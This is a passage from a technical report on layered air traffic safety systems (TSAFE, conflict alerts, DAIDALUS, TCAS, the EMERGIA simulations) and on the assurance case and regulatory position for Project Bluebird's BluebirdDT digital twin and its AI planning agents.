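V is the airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 8 NM a minute and 25 degrees of bank, R is 7.2 NM.

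Suppose two such aircraft are head-on at the same level, 37 NM apart and two minutes from losing separation. TSAFE issues a 30-degree right turn. The turn begins 56 seconds later, the typical response time for a data-link message in the study Cone used. By then the aircraft are 22 NM apart.

| Manoeuvre | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| One aircraft turns, calculated as an instant change of heading | 5.7 NM |
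| One aircraft turns, calculated with its real turning circle | 4.7 NM |
| Both aircraft turn right, calculated with their real turning circles | 9.1 NM |

The instant turn appears to resolve the conflict but the real one does not, which is one reason Erzberger and Heere include the turning circle from the start. Their other reason is independence, because they want TSAFE to be simple and self-contained, without relying on "any external and complex software function such as a trajectory engine". They therefore restrict each aircraft to a turn at a fixed bank angle followed by straight flight at constant speed. The path consists only of arcs and straight lines, so ordinary algebra gives the distance between the aircraft. If no permitted turn can preserve separation, TSAFE picks the one that keeps the aircraft furthest apart, whereas Mallard's search would return no plan.

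TSAFE is separate from the planner's simulator but relies on much of the same data. *TSAFE Interface Control Document v 2.0* (Paielli and Bach, 2013) lists the inputs of a research version that looks about 3 minutes ahead. They include radar tracks, wind, assigned routes and cleared levels, all of which a planner would also use. TSAFE can optionally estimate each aircraft's velocity from its successive positions instead of using the supplied values, which removes one shared source of error. An unrecorded clearance would still cause both programs to predict the wrong path until the aircraft visibly departed from its old route or level.

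### When TSAFE's manoeuvre disrupts the plan

TSAFE detects conflicts across the control centre's whole airspace by testing each flight against all the others every time that flight's radar data updates. But the turning equations of Erzberger and Heere cover only two aircraft. In a cluster, a turn that takes one aircraft clear of a second may point it at a third. TSAFE should detect the new conflict at the next radar updates, but with less time left to resolve it.

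The manoeuvre also doesn't include a turn back to the route. Two minutes after starting its 30-degree turn, A is about 7 NM to the side of its route and still moving away. Every rollout that kept A on the route is now out of date, including those used to approve clearances for other aircraft. The planner needs immediate notice of the turn so that it can replan around it.

A planner connected to TSAFE should also wait for TSAFE to release A's manoeuvre before sending A anything else, or the crew may receive two contradictory turns within a minute. TSAFE has a separate message for this release. In the version that Paielli and Bach describe, a new heading or level from outside TSAFE normally triggers an immediate conflict check, but not for a flight that TSAFE is controlling.

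Erzberger and Heere propose that controllers can hand a conflict to TSAFE, and that when the time left is below a set limit, TSAFE can send the manoeuvre to the aircraft without a controller's approval. This saves the seconds a review would take, but the controller loses a chance to notice C.

### Ground conflict alerts

The conflict alerts already in control rooms are simpler than forward simulation. The American Conflict Alert, for example, projects an aircraft's present motion and ignores its flight plan. It can therefore catch errors about the aircraft's intended route that a forward simulation would miss, as long as the radar data are correct.

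A check that ignores the plan can give unnecessary warnings. If aircraft A is climbing to 34,000 feet and aircraft B is crossing above at 35,000, a program that projects A's climb in a straight line will warn of a conflict that the clearance already prevents. A program that uses the clearance gives no warning, even if the pilot has misheard the level. As a compromise, TSAFE has an experimental critical level-off alert, which warns that an aircraft will immediately lose separation if it fails to stop at its cleared level. At 2,000 feet per minute, A passes 33,500 feet 15 seconds before it reaches that level.

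When three aircraft are in conflict, a pairwise alerting system can issue three warnings without offering a solution. The controller has about two minutes to find one, which doesn't leave time to compare many alternatives. If an automated planner has been running the sector, the controller may also not know which later clearances its plan depended on. The planner should then stop issuing clearances to those aircraft and treat the controller's instructions as fixed.

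### Detect-and-avoid software with a proof

A drone's pilot cannot look out of the window for other traffic and needs software to help avoid it. NASA's DAIDALUS, a detect-and-avoid program, calculates which headings, speeds and altitudes would bring the drone too close to other aircraft and displays them to the remote pilot as forbidden bands. NASA researchers verified DAIDALUS's core algorithms with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

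A proof that an algorithm is correct can rule out a geometric flaw that thousands of simulations might miss. But the proof assumes that the other aircraft will follow a simple projected path, and it cannot show that the sensors detected them. A verified algorithm will still give a wrong answer if it receives a wrong position.

DAIDALUS handles several threats by combining their bands, so a heading stays open only if it is safe from all of them. In heavy traffic the bands may cover every heading, and the program then looks for a manoeuvre that restores separation as soon as possible. The bands concern the drone's own next move, so they do not show whether that move will block an aircraft that a ground planner intended to send through the same airspace three minutes later.

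### Collision avoidance on board

TCAS is the most independent of these safeguards because it runs on the aircraft and uses no flight plans, clearances or ground computers. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if it detects a collision risk, issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

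Even TCAS relies on some of the same data as the ground systems. Like the controllers' radar, it gets another aircraft's altitude from that aircraft's transponder, so a faulty altitude report can mislead the planner, the conflict alert and TCAS together.

Airborne collision avoidance is also harder when several aircraft pose a threat at once. The best vertical escape from one aircraft may lead towards another, and pairwise coordination failed in some of the three-aircraft stress tests of ACAS X. The escape also does not account for cleared levels, so an aircraft that climbs several hundred feet to avoid one aircraft may infringe the vertical minimum with another above. Air traffic control may learn of the climb only from the pilot's report or a later radar reply.

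In the July 2002 collision over Überlingen in southern Germany, safeguards failed together and contradicted each other. Maintenance at the Zurich control centre had disabled both the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller noticed late that two aircraft were converging and told one of them, a Tupolev, to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the other aircraft, a Boeing, to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller.

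An automated planner would have to follow the same rule and stop instructing both aircraft as soon as it receives notice of a TCAS manoeuvre. Under ICAO's principles, developers also cannot use TCAS to justify a lower standard for the planner.

### What happens when the first layer fails

In a NASA simulation at two and three times normal traffic, medium-term automation, which acts several minutes before a loss of separation, solved over 98 per cent of conflicts. There can still be many left over. Erzberger's simulation of the Cleveland centre produced 5,963 conflicts in a day at triple traffic. If 2 per cent of those were unsolved, the short-range safeguards would face about 119 a day, or five an hour.

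If the medium-term layer stopped working altogether, the later safeguards would face about 250 conflicts an hour, so measurements made at five an hour would be a poor guide to their performance. Multiplying the failure rates of two layers assumes that the second works equally well whatever state the traffic is in when the first fails. This assumption is weakest when the first layer fails for a whole sector at once.

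*Agent-Based Modelling and Simulation of Trajectory Based Operations* (Blom and Bakker, 2016) tests this effect directly in a design called A3, in which aircraft separate themselves without help from the ground. Each aircraft broadcasts its planned route to the others. A planning layer checks for conflicts 10 minutes ahead and requires a new route to be clear for 15 minutes. A tactical layer checks 3 minutes ahead and requires a new heading to be clear for 4 minutes. Both layers search for a heading that avoids all the relevant aircraft at once. If there is none, they select the heading that falls least short of the minimum separation.

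A3 handled very dense traffic well when both layers were working. The researchers then blocked the broadcasts of planned routes, which crippled the planning layer. Aircraft now had much closer encounters about once every ten flight hours. The tactical layer had appeared to work very well while the planning layer kept its workload low, but it could not handle the same traffic mostly on its own.

### Blom and Bakker's comparison of air and ground

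The European EMERGIA project studied whether a ground-based version could match A3. Blom and Bakker used rare-event simulation, which concentrates computing time on runs heading towards a close encounter and then corrects the probabilities to account for this. Ordinary sampling would be impractical for failure rates this low, since by the 3/N rule it takes 30 million runs without a failure to support a rate below one in 10 million.

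The first ground-based version, which moved A3's two layers into the control centre and put controllers in the loop, performed far worse than A3. A separate team redesigned it as iA3G, in which the computer works through the whole chain of resolutions, including those needed because of earlier ones, before it sends any. It sends urgent messages first, a new tactical turn may not reverse the previous one, and tactical instructions reach the pilot without waiting for a controller's approval.

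In an encounter between eight aircraft, iA3G did slightly better than A3. For both designs, the probability of a close approach fell steeply with distance and then levelled off at a floor. The reliability of the equipment largely set that floor, just as the shared cause did in the fault tree. To match A3, the ground-based design needed these failure probabilities:

| Part | Required failure probability |
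|---|---|
| Aircraft's position transmitter | 1 in 100 million |
| Satellite navigation receiver | 1 in 10 million |
| Air traffic control computer | 1 in 10 million |
| Ground receiver for aircraft positions | 1 in 10 million |
| Radio frequencies too busy to use | 1 in 10 million |

If the figure for the control computer is read as a share of time, the computer is allowed about three seconds of downtime a year. Under the same limit, the eight-hour radio outage in Greece in January 2026 would use up about 9,000 years of allowed downtime.

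A3 can tolerate transmitter and ground equipment failure rates orders of magnitude higher than iA3G can, because its resolutions don't all pass through a single point. If aircraft A's transmitter fails, B no longer receives A's position and does nothing, but A still receives B's position and can turn away by itself. In iA3G, the ground computer no longer receives A's position and cannot resolve the conflict for either aircraft. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ground-based control, since the model gives the controllers no radar to replace the missing broadcasts.

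Blom and Bakker then simulated random traffic at about three times the density of one of Europe's busiest sectors in 2005. Eight aircraft flew in random directions at one level inside a square 62 NM wide, with copies of the square on every side so that the traffic never ran out. They also tested wind forecast errors of up to 60 knots, which reduced A3's spacing by about 1 NM.

The settings that had worked for iA3G in the eight-aircraft encounter did not carry over. The software that monitors whether aircraft follow their plans was too sensitive and needed wider tolerances. Even then, some close encounters remained, typically because a pilot took much longer than the average of 5.7 seconds to respond. The researchers increased the planning distance from 5 to 6 NM, repeated the short-term test every 5 seconds instead of every 15, limited turns to 30 degrees and allowed more time for delays.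 After these changes, aircraft came within about 3.3 NM of each other less often than the reference rate for present-day traffic, even with the worst wind error. The results still fell short of A3's and were statistically less certain.

The average response of 5.7 seconds is about a tenth of the 56 seconds that pilots typically took to start a turn in the data-link study. Crews would probably react faster to an urgent heading than to a new route, but two aircraft closing at 16 NM a minute would come about 13 NM closer in the extra 50 seconds. The model also assumes that pilots and controllers accept every proposal, that pilots enter it correctly and that messages arrive uncorrupted. All the aircraft fly level at the same speed, so the results provide no evidence about climbs and descents, where trajectory predictors do worst.

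EMERGIA supports the idea that two well-matched layers can handle dense traffic, but it does not support a particular accident rate for a real control centre.

### The assurance case for BluebirdDT

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is one type of assurance case, and other types can address other properties. Keane and colleagues are building an assurance case for BluebirdDT. Its top-level claim is that the twin "has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses", which for now are training and testing AI agents. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches what real aircraft did, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether it leaves out anything important.

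The argument has four branches, covering the data, the virtual airspace, the trajectory predictor and the AI agents that use them. Each branch divides into narrower claims specific enough to test. One claim is that the predictor reproduces the spread of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. Part of the evidence is a comparison of real and simulated airspeeds, measured by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and by the average amount values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. Keane and colleagues record why they chose airspeed and these measures, so critics can challenge the choices as well as the result.

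They do not yet claim that the twin has passed, and they leave operational safety out. They note that safety would become critical if the twin went into operational use, and that the argument for it would still depend on accuracy and fidelity. A safety case for the forward check would need at least these claims:

| Claim about the check | Evidence it would need | Coverage in the BluebirdDT case |
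|---|---|---|
| No clearance reaches an aircraft without a check against complete, current traffic data | Design of the link to the aircraft, and live monitoring of missing or late data | Data quality and age |
| Predictions stay within stated errors for the whole look-ahead time | Height and position errors by aircraft type and phase of flight | Partly |
| A pass means that separation is ensured | Rollouts without later instructions, compared with examiners' judgements | Outside its goal |
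| A rejection leaves enough time for a safe alternative | Success rates and computing times for clusters of different sizes | Outside its goal |
| Later safeguards do not fail for the same reasons | Analysis of shared causes, and tests with the check disabled | Outside its goal |

The second claim shows how a result can be good enough for training but too weak for operations. Keane and colleagues plan to measure errors over two intervals, the six seconds between radar updates and the time from one clearance to the next. A forward check would need error figures for 8, 10 and 12 minutes ahead. They also require the predictor to at least beat BADA. It did so on descending 737-800s, but its average error there, if constant, would add up to the vertical separation minimum in under two minutes. An operational threshold must be based on the separation minima and the available margins, not on the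 performance of an older model.

Fidelity also limits what the check could test. The twin cannot yet simulate holding patterns or conditional clearances, such as an instruction to reach a certain speed 12 miles before a waypoint. If a planner's last resort is to make an aircraft hold, the check cannot simulate it. The project also intends to exclude emergency, military and police aircraft from its data. Keane and colleagues propose monitoring live traffic for situations outside the twin's range and warning the agent that its predictions are no longer reliable. The agent might then hand control back to a person. An aircraft in an emergency would trigger this handover just as the controller's workload rose, so the safety case would have to cover the handover too.

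### What regulators require

The binding rules in Europe and Britain apply to any change in air traffic control, whether or not it involves AI. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, requires a provider of air traffic services to assess the safety of a change to its equipment, procedures or staffing before making it. Introducing an automated planner would be such a change, and so would a major update to one. The CAA recommends assurance cases as a way to show that safety requirements are met.

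For AI specifically, Keane and colleagues rely on a concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, because they expect the CAA's developing guidance to resemble it. The CAA and the FAA have also published draft guidance. EASA distinguishes three levels of AI:

- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 works in a team with a person.
- Level 3 acts with little or no supervision.

The concept paper covers the first two levels. Under its guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, show that the training data represent them, keep separate data for testing, and monitor whether the system stays within those conditions. They should also provide information about how uncertain the outputs are. BluebirdDT by itself would arguably count as Level 1, since it shows what a proposed clearance would do. Keane and colleagues place Project Bluebird's agents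 between Levels 2 and 3, because they can select and carry out actions while a person keeps some power to override them. Less of the guidance was written for planners that come closer to issuing clearances by themselves.

Language models fit EASA's guidance even less well. Keane and colleagues use one to write training scenarios and note that hybrid methods of this kind fall outside that guidance. A language model that proposed clearances would need its own safety argument, even if an enforced check tested its proposals.

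### Where deployment stands

Conflict alerts and TCAS are in daily use, but they warn people or act at the last moment. Of the tools meant to resolve conflicts earlier, Eurocontrol's ARGOS came closest to operation but was still a prototype when Carvell and colleagues wrote. Software that only balances traffic flows hours ahead neither proposes nor tests the clearances that keep two aircraft apart, so its introduction is not evidence that automated separation is ready.

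Project Bluebird's agents resolve conflicts, but so far only in simulation. The project now has access to a live stream of operational data and is preparing what Keane and colleagues call the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. It plans to follow this with trials of several agents in several sectors.

A shadow trial could supply evidence that replayed traffic cannot, because the twin would have to work with forecast winds instead of reconstructed ones and with uncorrected clearance records. Keane and colleagues want warnings when the data arrive late, and they plan to compare the live stream with quality-checked historical data. The trial could therefore measure how far predictions differ from what the aircraft actually do under working conditions. It could not test an agent's own clearances in the same way, because the real aircraft would still follow the controllers.
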